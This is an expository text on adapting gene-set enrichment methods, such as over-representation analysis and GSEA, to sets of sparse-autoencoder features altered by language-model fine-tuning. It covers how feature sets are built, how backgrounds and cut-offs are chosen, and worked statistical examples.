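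One remedy is to split the data. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory*, clustered the internal states of a language model as it solved mathematics problems. They formed the clusters on one part of the data, had another model name them using a second part, and evaluated the result on a third. Their clusters contain moments in a response, not features, but one can similarly form feature clusters from the differences on half of the prompts and test them on the other half. This removes chance effects of the prompts but not those of the training run, because both halves pass through the same fine-tuned model. Taking the clusters from one fine-tuned model and testing them on another, as users of perturbation sets do, is a stronger safeguard.

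### Six sources of feature sets

Researchers can build sets for language models in at least six ways. The genomic counterparts in the last column are loose.

| Source | Two features share a set if | Closest counterpart in genomics |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed taxonomy | A language model puts their labels in the same category | Gene Ontology terms |
| Label embeddings | Their labels are close in meaning | Sets mined from the text of papers |
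| Joint activity | They fire on the same tokens | Genes with correlated expression |
| Decoder directions | Their directions nearly align | Genes with similar sequences |
| Hierarchical dictionary | They share a higher-level feature | Broad terms above narrow ones |
| Elicitation prompts | Both respond to prompts for a behavior | Perturbation sets |

### Sets built from labels

Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, used a fixed taxonomy to study why reinforcement learning preserves general reasoning better than supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate worked solutions. They defined five cognitive behaviors: calculation, enumeration (listing every case), simulation (tracing a process step by step), fact retrieval, and diagnostic checking for errors. Each behavior had a rubric with a description, keywords and typical signs. A language model scored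 every feature label against each rubric from 0 to 1, and a feature counted as related to a behavior if it scored at least 0.5. At the middle layer of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, both kinds of training raised the share of features for fact retrieval and diagnostic checking, while the shares for calculation and simulation stayed about the same.

This approach follows the rule because the categories come from a theory of reasoning, not from the features that changed. It assumes that the labels are accurate and that the categories cover whatever matters. These five would miss a change in politeness, for example. The grader might also count a feature for error messages in software logs as self-checking, because the diagnostic rubric lists the keywords "error", "wrong" and "bug". Bai and colleagues guard against this by checking labels against the features' activity on prompts for each behavior.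 A harder problem is that they trained a separate dictionary for each model. They were therefore comparing the makeup of different dictionaries rather than changes in the same features, and that makeup can vary between training runs even for one model.

Unlabeled features can't be placed in a label-based set. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), 27 (19%) of the 140 features that distinguished high-scoring summaries from low-scoring ones had no label on Neuronpedia, a public site that hosts features and automatically written labels. An analyst who uses such labels should also leave unlabeled features out of the background, since they could never have been in a set.

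Clustering the labels avoids having to choose categories. A text-embedding model turns each label into a vector, and labels with nearby vectors form a cluster. The method assumes that similar labels belong to similar features. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 2,000 features of Llama 3.1 8B with a collision rate, which rises when features with dissimilar directions get similar labels. The rate was 15.9% for Neuronpedia's default labels, 6.7% for labels written by Claude and 3.7% for labels from the paper's own method. In one collision, one feature responded to HTML and page styling and the other to code that fills databases, but both default labels began "Technical terms related to". Clusters of such labels may partly reflect the labeling model's stock phrases.

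### How often a feature fires on text that fits its label

Both label-based methods work only as well as the labels. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, tested labels by having a language model write new sentences from the label alone. A sentence passed if it activated the feature at least half as strongly as the strongest of the feature's top ten examples. With labels written by Neuronpedia's standard method, the pass rate ranged from 9% to 75% across four layers in each of three models, and only two of the twelve rates exceeded 36%. Each rate is a rough estimate because it comes from ten features. Faulty labels were typically too broad. For example, one label described English negative contractions with "n't", but the feature fired on "can't" and not on "won't" or "don't".

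He et al. ran a similar test and got similar results. Text written from Neuronpedia's default labels activated the feature 16–38% of the time, depending on the model and layer. Text written from labels by GPT-5, a stronger model, activated it 19–54% of the time. One feature responded to the Dart programming language, but its default label described web development and programming instructions in general. A sentence about HTML matched this label but did not activate the feature at all.

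When a sentence fails to activate a feature, the label may be wrong or the feature may be unreliable. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested reliability without using labels. They showed a language model 15 passages that activate a feature and asked for ten similar ones. On average, features in dictionaries of about 65,000 features for Gemma 2 2B fired on 92–94% of the new passages, and features in dictionaries of a million fired on 85–87%. Human judges found 79% of a sample of the failed passages indistinguishable from real examples, close to the 83% for actual examples, so most of the failures were not due to poorly written passages. Of 1,347 features that scored well on a standard test of interpretability, 82 still fired on half of the new passages or fewer.

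These figures make the features look somewhat better than they are. Tian and colleagues counted any activity as success, and they first excluded rare features and those that need a long context, which removed 51% of the features in the smaller dictionaries and 79% in the largest. Even so, the gap between roughly 90% and roughly 30% suggests that the labels are the bigger problem. In preliminary trials, giving the language model the label along with the examples made its passages less likely to activate the feature.

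Broad labels put features in sets where they don't belong, which mainly hides real patterns. In the chat-layout example, ten of the set's 100 features were on the changed list, which chance would produce about 3 times in 100,000. Suppose 10% of the features for financial risk also changed, but only 40 of the 100 features in that set really concern financial risk. If the other 60 changed at the dictionary's usual rate of 2%, only about five of the set's features will be on the list. Chance produces five or more about 5% of the time. Labeling errors create false patterns only when they are correlated with the changes, for example if the labeling model gives the same vague label about conversation to many unrelated features that chat training alters.

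### Sets built from activity and direction

Analysts can also form sets without labels and use labels only to name them afterwards. The Geneformer atlas grouped features by joint activity, which it measured with pointwise mutual information:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(i,j)=\log_2\frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}$$

Here $P(i)$ is the share of tokens on which feature $i$ fires, and $P(i,j)$ is the share on which both features fire. If two features each fire on 1% of tokens, we would expect both to fire on 0.01% by chance. If both fire on 0.16%, their PMI is 4. An algorithm for finding communities in networks sorted the features into 141 modules, between 6 and 12 per layer. In the first layer, the modules matched recognizable activities of the cell, such as DNA replication, immune signaling and metabolism. But the modules averaged more than 500 features each, and a set that large would probably obscure a specific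 behavior like flattery.

The method assumes that features that fire together have related functions. They might instead fire together because their subjects come up in the same documents. Features with closely related meanings may also rarely fire together. Tian and colleagues describe a known effect called feature absorption, in which sparse training keeps a general mathematics feature from firing whenever a more specific algebra feature fires. Grouping features by whether they fire on the same token would tend to separate these two.

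Grouping features by decoder direction requires no text. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared features from two dictionaries for GPT-2 small. For pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.5, similarity of direction accounted for 87% of the variation in how similarly the features fired. But few pairs are that close. In the Geneformer dictionaries, the average absolute similarity between two features was between 0.03 and 0.04. Clustering a whole dictionary therefore depends heavily on similarities far below 0.5, where direction is not known to be a good guide to how similarly features fire.

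Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, object that a single direction leaves out the contexts in which a feature fires. They add that directions from different layers aren't comparable, because each layer's dictionary reconstructs different activations. They group features by meaning in a more literal way, representing each feature by its $K$ strongest contexts, weighted by activity:

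$$\mu_i=\sum_t w_{i,t}\,\delta_{z_t},\qquad w_{i,t}=\frac{f_i(t)}{\sum_s f_i(s)}$$

The vector $z_t$ joins the model's activations at token $t$ from all layers end to end, and $\delta_{z_t}$ marks that point. The distance between two features is the smallest total cost of rearranging one weighted collection of contexts into the other, known as the Wasserstein distance:

$$D(i,j)=\min_{\pi}\sum_{p,q}\pi_{pq}\,c(z_p,z_q)$$

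Here $\pi_{pq}$ is the weight moved from context $p$ to context $q$, and $c$ is the cost per unit of weight, which grows with the distance between the two contexts. Suppose the bridge feature fires only on the token "Bridge", while the tourist-attractions feature has three-quarters of its weight on that token and a quarter on "Louvre". A quarter of the weight has to move, so the distance between the features is a quarter of the cost of moving one unit between the two tokens. An ordinary clustering method then groups features that are close.

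Cao and colleagues use this to condense diagrams of the features behind a single answer, such as the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Its most useful property for feature differences is that multiplying a feature's activity by a constant leaves all its distances unchanged, so a feature whose only change is firing twice as strongly after fine-tuning stays where it was. But a feature that starts to fire in new contexts moves, so an analyst who wants the sets to be independent of the differences should compute the contexts from the base model only. Using only the strongest contexts is a weakness for features like transit infrastructure in the travel example, which changed by firing weakly in many more places.

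A hierarchical dictionary comes with its features already grouped. Leask and colleagues made one by training a second, smaller autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first. The second autoencoder approximated the directions of 49,152 GPT-2 features with 2,304 higher-level features, using about four for each direction. It broke the Albert Einstein feature down into science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E. If each set contains all the features that share a higher-level feature, the average set has about 85 members, and most features belong to several sets, as genes do in the Gene Ontology.

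Given the labels of a feature's higher-level features, GPT-4o mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time. Guessing would get 20%, so the groupings are meaningful. But they captured only 55% of the variance in the directions, and some would make poor themes. For example, the rugby feature is grouped with sports, with Ireland and with words that start with R.

### Sets built from prompts

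The closest equivalent to a perturbation set is the set of features that activate when the base model processes prompts written to elicit a known behavior. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) uses only one feature, the one with the highest average activity in the base model across its prompts, and measures it in versions of the model trained with different alignment methods. It uses only tokens that carry content, to avoid picking a feature for the chat template.

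Selecting features by high average activity can still pick out ones that fire on nearly everything, so choosing a set also requires contrasting prompts that lack the behavior. Galichin and colleagues used such a contrast in their refusal study, and the features they selected from the base model barely overlapped with those from the chat model, so the choice of model matters. Selecting from the fine-tuned model breaks the rule, since a feature may qualify because fine-tuning strengthened it. Selecting from the base model avoids this problem but misses features that start to fire on the behavior only during fine-tuning, so the behavior may have changed even if a set chosen this way shows no enrichment.

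### Sets tied to one dictionary

Whatever its source, a feature set is a list of entries in one particular dictionary. Leask and colleagues conclude that dictionaries do not find canonical units, which would form a unique and complete list of features that cannot be divided further.

Researchers tested whether a smaller GPT-2 dictionary was complete by inserting features from a larger one. If the reconstruction improved, the feature held information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it got worse, the smaller dictionary already represented that information and the inserted feature duplicated it. Features whose closest match in the smaller dictionary had a cosine similarity below 0.7 tended to improve the reconstruction. In a dictionary of 1,536 features, 657, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close match in the dictionary half its size, so no set drawn from the smaller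 dictionary could include them.

The breakdown of Einstein shows that features are often divisible, and Leask and colleagues explain why with an example. A small dictionary might represent three colors and three shapes with six features. A larger one might have nine, one for each combination, because sparse training favors fewer active features and a blue square then needs one instead of two. Suppose that fine-tuning changes only how the model represents blue. Only the blue feature changes in the small dictionary, but the blue circle, blue square and blue triangle features all change in the large one. A third of the features in each shape's set have then changed, although the fine-tuning had nothing to do with shape.

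Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features on the same GPT-2 activations with different random seeds. On average, a feature had a close match in about 75% of the other dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose found only 30% overlap for Llama 3 8B, but their dictionary was far larger. Most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable ones were mostly about spelling and punctuation, and 39% of their labels contained the word "substring", compared with 11% for stable features. Together, the unstable features covered much the same region of activation space in every run, so retraining mainly changed how the dictionary divided up that region.

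This is encouraging for set analysis, as long as the analyst defines a set by a procedure rather than a list of feature numbers. The same rubric, prompts or clustering rule can then produce sets in dictionaries with other seeds and sizes, and the analyst can check whether the same sets stand out. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. In an enrichment study, the analyst must choose the size before seeing the results, because picking the one that gives the most striking enrichment is another way of fitting the sets to the differences.

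## Testing whether a set is over-represented among the changed features

Once the sets are fixed and the features are ranked by how much they changed, the simplest test is to cut the ranked list at some point and count how many members of a set lie above the cut. Biologists call this over-representation analysis. Ziemann, Schroeter and Bora (2024), in *Two subtle problems with overrepresentation analysis*, report that seven of the eight most popular enrichment tools in papers from 2019 worked this way. They attribute this popularity to convenience, since a user only has to paste a list of genes into a website.

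### The two-by-two table

In an invented example, a dictionary has 65,536 features, and 200 of them form a set about financial risk. An analyst ranks all the features by their change in mean activation and counts the top 1,000 as changed. Twelve of those 1,000 belong to the set. Every feature is either in the set or outside it, and either changed or unchanged, so four counts describe the whole dictionary:

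| | Changed | Unchanged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the set | 12 | 188 | 200 |
| Outside the set | 988 | 64,348 | 65,336 |
| Total | 1,000 | 64,536 | 65,536 |

The set makes up 0.3% of the dictionary, so if membership had nothing to do with change, we would expect about three members among the 1,000 changed features. Twelve is four times as many. To find out how often chance alone would produce such an excess, imagine an urn with 65,536 balls, 200 of them red, from which someone draws 1,000 without putting any back. Write $N$ for the number of features in the background, $K$ for the number in the set and $n$ for the number that changed. The probability of drawing exactly $j$ red balls is

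$$P(X=j)=\binom{K}{j}\binom{N-K}{n-j}\Big/\binom{N}{n}$$

The numerator multiplies the number of ways to pick $j$ members of the set by the number of ways to pick the other $n-j$ features from outside it. The denominator is the number of ways to pick any $n$ features. This is the hypergeometric distribution. The p-value is the probability of an overlap at least as large as the observed one, $k$:

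$$p=\sum_{j=k}^{\min(K,\,n)}P(X=j)$$

Here the probability of an overlap of exactly 12 is about 0.00005, and of exactly 13 about 0.00001. Larger overlaps add very little, so $p$ is about 0.00007. Some tools use a chi-squared or binomial test on the same four counts, but Goeman and Bühlmann say the choice rarely matters in practice. All these tests compare members with non-members, so a set passes only if a larger share of its features changed than of the rest of the dictionary. They also treat features as independent draws, which makes $p$ too small when related features change together.

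An analyst who tests hundreds of sets has to correct for the number of tests. With 500 sets, multiplying the financial-risk set's p-value by 500 gives 0.03, so the set would remain significant even after this strict correction. Many biologists skip this step. In *Urgent need for consistent standards in functional enrichment analysis*, Wijesooriya, Jadaan and colleagues (2022) surveyed 186 articles and found that only 119 of 221 analyses with a statistical test described any correction. Some software also undercounts the tests. Ziemann and colleagues found tools that leave out sets with no members on the changed list, even though checking those sets for overlap is also a test. In their simulations, counting those sets made the reported results more precise, but more of the sets that had really changed were missed.

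### Which features belong in the background

The table treats all 65,536 features as candidates for the list. Suppose, however, that only 12,000 of them, including 180 from the set, ever fire on the test prompts in either model. The other 53,536 have an activity of zero before and after fine-tuning, so their feature difference is zero whatever the fine-tuning did to them. Without them, the table looks like this:

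| | Changed | Unchanged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the set | 12 | 168 | 180 |
| Outside the set | 988 | 10,832 | 11,820 |
| Total | 1,000 | 11,000 | 12,000 |

The set makes up 1.5% of the features that fire, so we would now expect 15 members on the list. It has 12, and a random list would have 12 or more about 83% of the time. The apparent enrichment came from the prompts. If many of them concern money, features for financial risk fire more often than most, and only features that fire can make the list. The first calculation would therefore have shown enrichment after almost any fine-tuning.

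The same mistake is common in biology. *Avoiding the pitfalls of gene set enrichment analysis with SetRank* describes an analyst who compares brain tumors with healthy brain tissue and uses the whole genome as the background. Gene sets for brain development or for signaling between nerve cells will appear significant even if the tumor has not affected them, because their genes make up a larger share of any list of genes active in the brain than of the whole genome.

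*Multiple sources of bias confound functional enrichment analysis of global -omics data* (Timmons, Szkop and Gallagher, 2015) traces this bias to three sources: the equipment covers some kinds of genes better than others, some genes give a signal that never changes, and each tissue uses only a specialized part of the genome. One widely used measuring chip covers genes linked to acetylation, a chemical modification of proteins, so heavily that comparing the chip's genes with the whole genome gives a p-value below $10^{-50}$ before anyone has measured a sample. Dictionaries have the same three problems. They capture some topics in more detail than others, some of their features fire too rarely to measure, and any collection of prompts activates only some of their features.

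One of their cases is a study of muscle biopsies taken before and after bed rest. The researchers ran about 40,000 t-tests without correcting for the number of tests, then tested the resulting list against a commercial database's default background. The significant pathways concerned metabolism and protein handling, which made sense for idle muscle, and the researchers took this as evidence that their list was sound. But muscle always expresses many such genes, so a random list of muscle genes would have looked just as sensible. Timmons and colleagues report that, in their own work, using a proper background tends to reduce or eliminate the significance of such results. They also warn against basing an interpretation on p-values around $10^{-3}$ or $10^{-4}$, which are not much larger than the 0.00007 in the invented example.

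Seven years after this advice, Wijesooriya and colleagues found that only eight of 197 over-representation analyses described an appropriate background. Most of the others did not define one, so readers cannot tell how many of the results are wrong. The team also reanalyzed seven experiments in which about 38% of known genes were detectable, using first the detectable genes and then the whole genome as the background. On average, only 44% of the gene sets that were significant with either background were significant with both. Using the wrong background distorted the results more than skipping the correction for multiple tests did. The researchers expect the problem to be worse when a smaller share of genes is detectable, and in the invented example only 18% of the dictionary fires.

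Methods that score a whole set instead of counting members above a cut-off can have a similar weakness. Tripathi, Glazko and Emmert-Streib (2013), in *Ensuring the statistical soundness of competitive gene set approaches*, simulated 150 sets of 50 genes and changed half the genes in 100 of the sets. They then added as many as 5,000 unchanged genes that belonged to no set. With these genes added, one method detected 17 times as many of the changed sets, a second about four times as many, and GSEA, the most popular method, more than three times as many. Two other methods were unaffected. Tripathi and colleagues object that the added genes are noise, which should not make a test more sensitive.

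Part of this sensitivity is by design, since the test compares a set with everything else. Features that fired and stayed the same are evidence that the set changed more than others did. Including features that could not have changed adds no evidence, but it affects the two-by-two test in the same way, because it increases $N$ and so lowers the expected overlap, $Kn/N$. In the example with 12,000 firing features, adding 14,000 silent ones from outside the set would cut the expected overlap from 15 to about 7 and push $p$ below 0.05.

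A background can also be too small. Ziemann and colleagues found that some tools drop, without warning, every gene that belongs to none of the sets in the chosen library. KEGG covers only 2,727 genes, so a tool using it may discard most of the genes the experiment measured. Restoring the dropped genes raised the number of significant sets by 31% to 94% in most of their comparisons. So in a language model, a feature whose label fits none of the categories still belongs in the background as a non-member. Unlabeled features have to be left out of the background, so they should also be removed from the list of changed features.

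When the feature difference comes from activity on prompts, a reasonable background contains every feature that fired at least a minimum number of times in the two models combined. Combining the counts keeps features that started to fire only after fine-tuning, which may be the most interesting ones. *TRAIL-UKB* (2026), which describes a dictionary for a model of patients' disease histories, sets the minimum at ten. This removes an eighth of its 8,192 features, since 480 never fired and another 545 fired fewer than ten times. The analyst should then trim each set to the features in the background, as the software described in *paraORA* does automatically. This trimming reduced the set of 200 to 180.

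When the analyst ranks crosscoder features by relative decoder norm, the right background is instead every feature that was active in training, because the norms are fixed after training and do not depend on the test prompts. If the crosscoder forces some features to be shared, the background should exclude them, because their norms are equal by construction and they cannot rank as changed.

A background made up of the features that fired also depends on the prompts used. *Transcriptomics for Clinical and Experimental Biology Research* compares clinical studies of human muscle and finds that each yields its own list of detectable genes, with biases that only partly reflect muscle biology. Two sets of financial prompts would probably activate somewhat different features too, so a published analysis should include the background as well as the list of changes. Finding out what changed across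 the whole model requires broader prompts, because adding features that did not fire to the background provides no information about them.

### Where to cut the list

The 1,000 in the example was also a choice. Goeman and Bühlmann mention cut-offs as simple as the 100 genes with the smallest p-values and others based on the false discovery rate. To compare language models, Kempf and colleagues ranked features by the absolute difference in their frequency between the two models' answers and kept the top ones. This puts rises and falls on the same list, so if a set about tables were enriched, the analyst would not know whether the new model draws more tables or fewer. Wijesooriya and colleagues avoided this in their reanalysis by testing increases and decreases separately.

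Pan, Lih and Cohen (2005), in *Effects of threshold choice on biological conclusions*, found that moving the cut-off "dramatically affected" which functions appeared over-represented. It is easy to see how this can happen. Suppose the 180 firing features for financial risk are spread through the ranking of 12,000 as follows (the numbers are again invented):

| Features counted as changed | Expected in the set | Found in the set | $p$ |
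|---|---|---|---|
| Top 100 | 1.5 | 5 | 0.02 |
| Top 1,000 | 15 | 12 | 0.83 |
| Top 3,000 | 45 | 60 | 0.007 |

A few members of the set changed a lot, and many others changed moderately. Neither pattern shows up in the top 1,000. An analyst who tried all three cut-offs and reported only the lowest p-value, 0.007, would overstate the evidence. Pan and colleagues recommend checking whether a conclusion holds over a range of cut-offs. This works best if the analyst names the main cut-off beforehand and also publishes the results for the others.

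If statistical significance determines which genes make the list, the list's length depends on the amount of data and the strength of the effect. At a false discovery rate of 5%, one of the experiments that Wijesooriya and colleagues reanalyzed had 230 changed genes out of 14,288, and another had 8,588 out of 15,182. When more than half the background is on the list, even if every gene in a set changed, the set's genes are less than twice as common on the list as in the background. Researchers who study language models can usually add prompts easily, and with enough prompts even tiny differences become significant. Requiring a minimum size of change prevents this, but researchers still have to choose the minimum.

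Mubeen, Kodamullil and colleagues (2022), in *On the influence of several factors on pathway enrichment analysis*, describe the cut-offs in over-representation analysis as arbitrary and at times harsh. In the method comparisons they review, over-representation analysis sometimes ranked the relevant pathway near the top and sometimes did not. They also cite evidence that it suits experiments with large changes, which fine-tuning does not usually produce.

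### Seven categories of features altered by fine-tuning

Chopra's May 2026 study of Gemma 3 1B shows how both problems arise. Chopra trained separate copies of the model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, to solve school arithmetic problems and to refuse harmful requests, using 2,000 examples for each task. Chopra also trained a fourth copy to call software tools, using only 50 examples. Chopra then applied frozen sparse autoencoders to the activations from before and after training, at layers 7, 13 and 22 of the model's 26 layers.

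Training changed the autoencoders' output much more than it seemed to change the activation vectors. After training on sentence pairs, the cosine similarity between old and new activations at layer 22 was 0.960, but the similarity between old and new feature activities was only 0.557. For arithmetic, the figures were 0.968 and 0.708. Chopra concludes that the activations' meaning changed substantially even though they appeared stable.

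The contrast is real, but its size is hard to interpret. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.96 still differ by 28% of their length. The autoencoders also set every feature below a learned threshold to zero, so a small shift can switch a feature on or off. Random noise of the same size would therefore lower the similarity of the feature activities too, and Chopra does not measure by how much. The drop also does not imply that the dictionary has stopped fitting the model, since Galichin and colleagues found that reconstruction was only slightly worse in chat models.

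Chopra's tally of seven categories starts from the main directions of drift. Chopra kept enough directions to account for 90% of the variance in the differences, up to a maximum of 50, and shifted 500 of the base model's activation vectors by one standard deviation along each. Chopra counted directions that switched unusually many features on or off as outliers, and each outlier contributed ten features to the tally. GPT-5.4-mini sorted these features into persona, structure, code, reasoning, safety, multilingual and collateral (unrelated trivia).

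The number of code features in each tally was:

| Training task | Layer 7 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Arithmetic | 1 of 10 | 5 of 20 |
| Tool calling | 3 of 10 | 13 of 50 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 3 of 30 | 2 of 10 |

Because ten features are very few compared with a dictionary of 262,144, a binomial calculation is accurate enough to check the four out of ten that made code the largest category for sentence pairs. If a share $q$ of the eligible features concern code, the probability of finding four or more among ten is

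$$P(X\ge 4)=\sum_{j=4}^{10}\binom{10}{j}q^{\,j}(1-q)^{10-j}$$

This gives the earlier figures of 22% for $q=0.25$ and about 1% (1.3% before rounding) for $q=0.10$. For arithmetic, chance would produce five or more out of twenty 59% of the time at $q=0.25$ and 4% of the time at $q=0.10$. Both results are unremarkable if a quarter of the features are about code, and somewhat surprising if a tenth are.

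A high base rate of code features in the dictionary would also explain why they turn up whatever the task, without Chopra's idea of general scaffolding. Across the four tasks, 24 of the 90 features at layer 22 (27%) concern code. Random draws would give about the same share if a quarter of the dictionary's features concerned code. Google PAIR's map has many programming features, which makes such a share plausible, though the map shows a different dictionary.

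A random sample of 500 features would be enough to estimate the real share to within about four percentage points. The sample should come from features that could have switched on or off. At most 50,000 of the 262,144 features would be eligible, even if each of the 500 shifted vectors activated 100 features with no overlap. GPT-5.4-mini would also have to sort the sample under the same instructions, because their wording can affect the results. The instructions describe the features as coming from a study of fine-tuning, call for the goal of fine-tuning that best explains each one, and place technical documentation under code. They also make "collateral" the default for anything that seems unrelated to an assistant's abilities, so a high count in that category means little without a base rate.

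A cut-off explains another of the study's findings. Chopra reports that safety training was the only task to affect more features at layer 7 than at layer 22, by 30 to 10, and concludes that it acts mainly on early layers. But Chopra selected exactly ten features per outlier direction, and every total in this comparison is ten times the number of directions. The 30 and the 10 therefore appear to mean three directions and one, and would be the same however many features each direction had switched.

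Even the three directions may be a product of the selection rule. Chopra counted a direction as an outlier if its score was more than 1.5 standard deviations above the average, and took the five highest-scoring directions if none qualified. At layer 7, one direction accounted for 89.3% of the variance after safety training, so one or two more were probably enough to reach 90%. None of three scores can be more than about 1.41 standard deviations above their average, so if Chopra kept three directions, none could have qualified and the fallback rule would have selected all three. The high count would then mean that the change at layer 7 was unusually simple, nearly the opposite of the published reading.

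Safety training does not stand out in the similarity scores, which do not depend on either cut-off. The similarity of the feature activities after safety training was 0.898 at layer 7 and 0.707 at layer 22, almost identical to the scores for arithmetic, 0.894 and 0.708. The later layer changed more for every task.

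## Scoring many small changes together without a cut-off

With a cut-off, a feature just below the line counts the same as one that did not change. If fine-tuning shifts a hundred related features slightly, few of them may pass the cut-off, and over-representation analysis can miss the shift. Emmert-Streib and Glazko (2011), in *Pathway Analysis of Expression Data*, note a general belief that many diseases involve changes like this, too moderate to detect in single genes.

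### A pathway whose genes all changed slightly

Pathway Commons' online tutorial *Gene Set Enrichment Analysis* traces the best-known method without a cut-off to a 2003 study of type 2 diabetes by Mootha and colleagues. They measured more than 22,000 genes in muscle from 43 men: 17 with normal blood sugar control, 8 with impaired control and 18 with diabetes. After correction for the number of tests, no single gene differed significantly between the groups.

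They then tested 149 gene sets, chosen without looking at these results. The highest-scoring set contained 106 genes for oxidative phosphorylation, the process by which cells use oxygen to turn nutrients into energy. Expression of a typical gene in the set was only about 20% lower in the diabetic men than in the healthy ones, but 94 of the 106 genes had lower expression.

The team shuffled the diagnoses among the men 1,000 times to see how often chance would do as well, and recorded the best score among the 149 sets each time. The best shuffled score beat the real one 29 times, so p = 0.029. This p-value already accounts for the number of sets, because the best score in each shuffle was also chosen from 149. The p-value is far less extreme than a split of 94 to 12 suggests, because genes in one pathway tend to rise and fall together.

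*Gene set enrichment analysis* (Subramanian, Tamayo and colleagues, 2005) reanalyzed the data with a revised method and obtained p = 0.008 and a false discovery rate of 4%. Counting the overlap with a list of changed genes gave p = 0.08 and a false discovery rate of 50%. The comparison is somewhat biased toward the revised method, because the team revised it knowing what it should find in these data.

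Later evidence on the pathway is mixed. Subramanian and colleagues cite supporting evidence from other expression studies and from experiments on living people. But *Gene Expression in Skeletal Muscle Biopsies from People with Type 2 Diabetes* (2009) found no significant change in the pathway as a group, although expression of several individual genes for energy production was lower. The paper suggests that the disagreement is partly because its measuring chip covered about twice as many transcripts.

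### Why pooling finds weak effects

Suppose a set has 100 features, and fine-tuning raised each of them by 0.3 standard errors (a standard error is the typical size of the chance variation in a measurement). Tested alone, each feature has about a 6% chance of reaching p < 0.05, compared with 5% for a feature that did not change, so testing the features one by one is almost useless for detecting the change.

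Added together, the 100 shifts come to 30. The chance variations partly cancel, and if they are independent, their sum has a typical size of only $\sqrt{100}=10$. With $z_i$ for the difference of feature $i$ in standard errors and $m$ for the number of features, the combined score is

$$Z=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}z_i=\sqrt m\,\bar z=10\times0.3=3$$

A score of 3 or more would occur by chance about 0.1% of the time. If the same 100 features belonged to a background of 12,000 and an analyst counted the top 1,000 as changed, about 14 would make the list, compared with 8 expected by chance. That gives a p-value of about 0.04, so using the cut-off loses most of the evidence.

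*Gene Set Analysis*, a review, describes a method called PAGE that uses nearly the same calculation. It first subtracts the average change of all genes, so a set scores highly only if it moved more than the rest:

$$Z_S=\frac{(\mu_S-\mu)\sqrt m}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu_S$ is the average change in the set, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over all genes. The review reports that PAGE is very sensitive but produces many false positives. One likely reason is that it assumes the genes in a set are independent, and when they vary together the combined score is too large.

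A high combined score also does not show that a change is important, because the score grows with the number of prompts. With four times as many prompts, the same shifts would each be 0.6 standard errors and the score would be 6, even though the model is the same. Subramanian and colleagues argue that a 20% increase in every gene of a metabolic pathway may matter more than a 20-fold increase in one, because each gene contributes to the flow through the pathway. Experiments on the model's behavior would be needed to show whether many small feature changes add up in the same way.

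### Walking down the ranked list

Gene set enrichment analysis (GSEA), the method of Subramanian and colleagues, starts by ranking all the genes from the largest rise to the largest fall. According to Das and colleagues, the exact measure used to rank genes hardly matters. The choice does matter for features. In the travel-agency example, change in frequency, change in mean activation and relative decoder norm each put a different feature first.

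GSEA then walks down the list with a running sum, which rises at each member of the set and falls at each non-member. For a set $S$ with $m$ of the $N$ features, the sum after rank $i$ is

$$D(i)=\frac{\sum_{j\le i,\;j\in S}|r_j|^{\alpha}}{\sum_{j\in S}|r_j|^{\alpha}}-\sum_{j\le i,\;j\notin S}\frac{1}{N-m}$$

where $r_j$ is the difference at rank $j$ and the exponent $\alpha$ sets how much large differences count. The enrichment score is the value of $D(i)$ farthest from zero. It is positive for a set concentrated near the top and negative for one near the bottom.

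In an invented example, a set contains three of ten features, at ranks 1, 3 and 4. With $\alpha=0$, each member adds 1/3 and each non-member subtracts 1/7. With $\alpha=1$, each member adds its difference divided by the set's total, 3.0 + 1.8 + 1.2 = 6.0.

| Rank | Difference | In the set | Sum, $\alpha=0$ | Sum, $\alpha=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | Yes | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 2.2 | No | 0.190 | 0.357 |
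| 3 | 1.8 | Yes | 0.524 | 0.657 |
| 4 | 1.2 | Yes | **0.857** | **0.857** |
| 5 | 0.9 | No | 0.714 | 0.714 |
| 6 | 0.5 | No | 0.571 | 0.571 |
| 7 | 0.2 | No | 0.429 | 0.429 |
| 8 | −0.4 | No | 0.286 | 0.286 |
| 9 | −1.0 | No | 0.143 | 0.143 |
| 10 | −1.6 | No | 0 | 0 |

Both versions peak at 0.857. Of the 120 ways to place three members among ten ranks, only four give a score at least this high. The weights make no difference here because all three members have been counted by the time the score peaks. If the third member were at rank 7 instead of rank 4, the unweighted score would fall to 0.524 but the weighted one only to 0.817, because a member with a difference of 0.2 has little weight.

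The original 2003 method used equal weights, and Subramanian and colleagues found that it gave high scores to some sets bunched in the middle of the list. In a comparison of cells from men and women, a set of immune-signaling genes with no real link to sex reached p = 0.023. With unequal weights, its p-value rose to 0.54. Equal weights also missed some real changes. The *Supporting Text* to the paper describes 40 genes that the tumor-suppressor protein p53 is known to switch on. In cells with working p53, many of these genes were near the top of the list but others were scattered, and the set was significant only with unequal weights. The *Supporting Text* recommends $\alpha=1$ for nearly all uses.

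Weighting also keeps the order of features tied at zero from affecting the score. With a frozen autoencoder, there may be many such ties, and their order is arbitrary. Reordering them can change an equally weighted score, but not one weighted by the size of each shift, because members that did not shift add nothing to the weighted sum.

Raw scores can't be compared between sets of different sizes. If members were scattered independently and at random in a long list, the unweighted score would average about 0.17 (ignoring its sign) for a set of 25 and 0.04 for a set of 400. A score of 0.15 would therefore be unremarkable for the small set and very strong for the large one.

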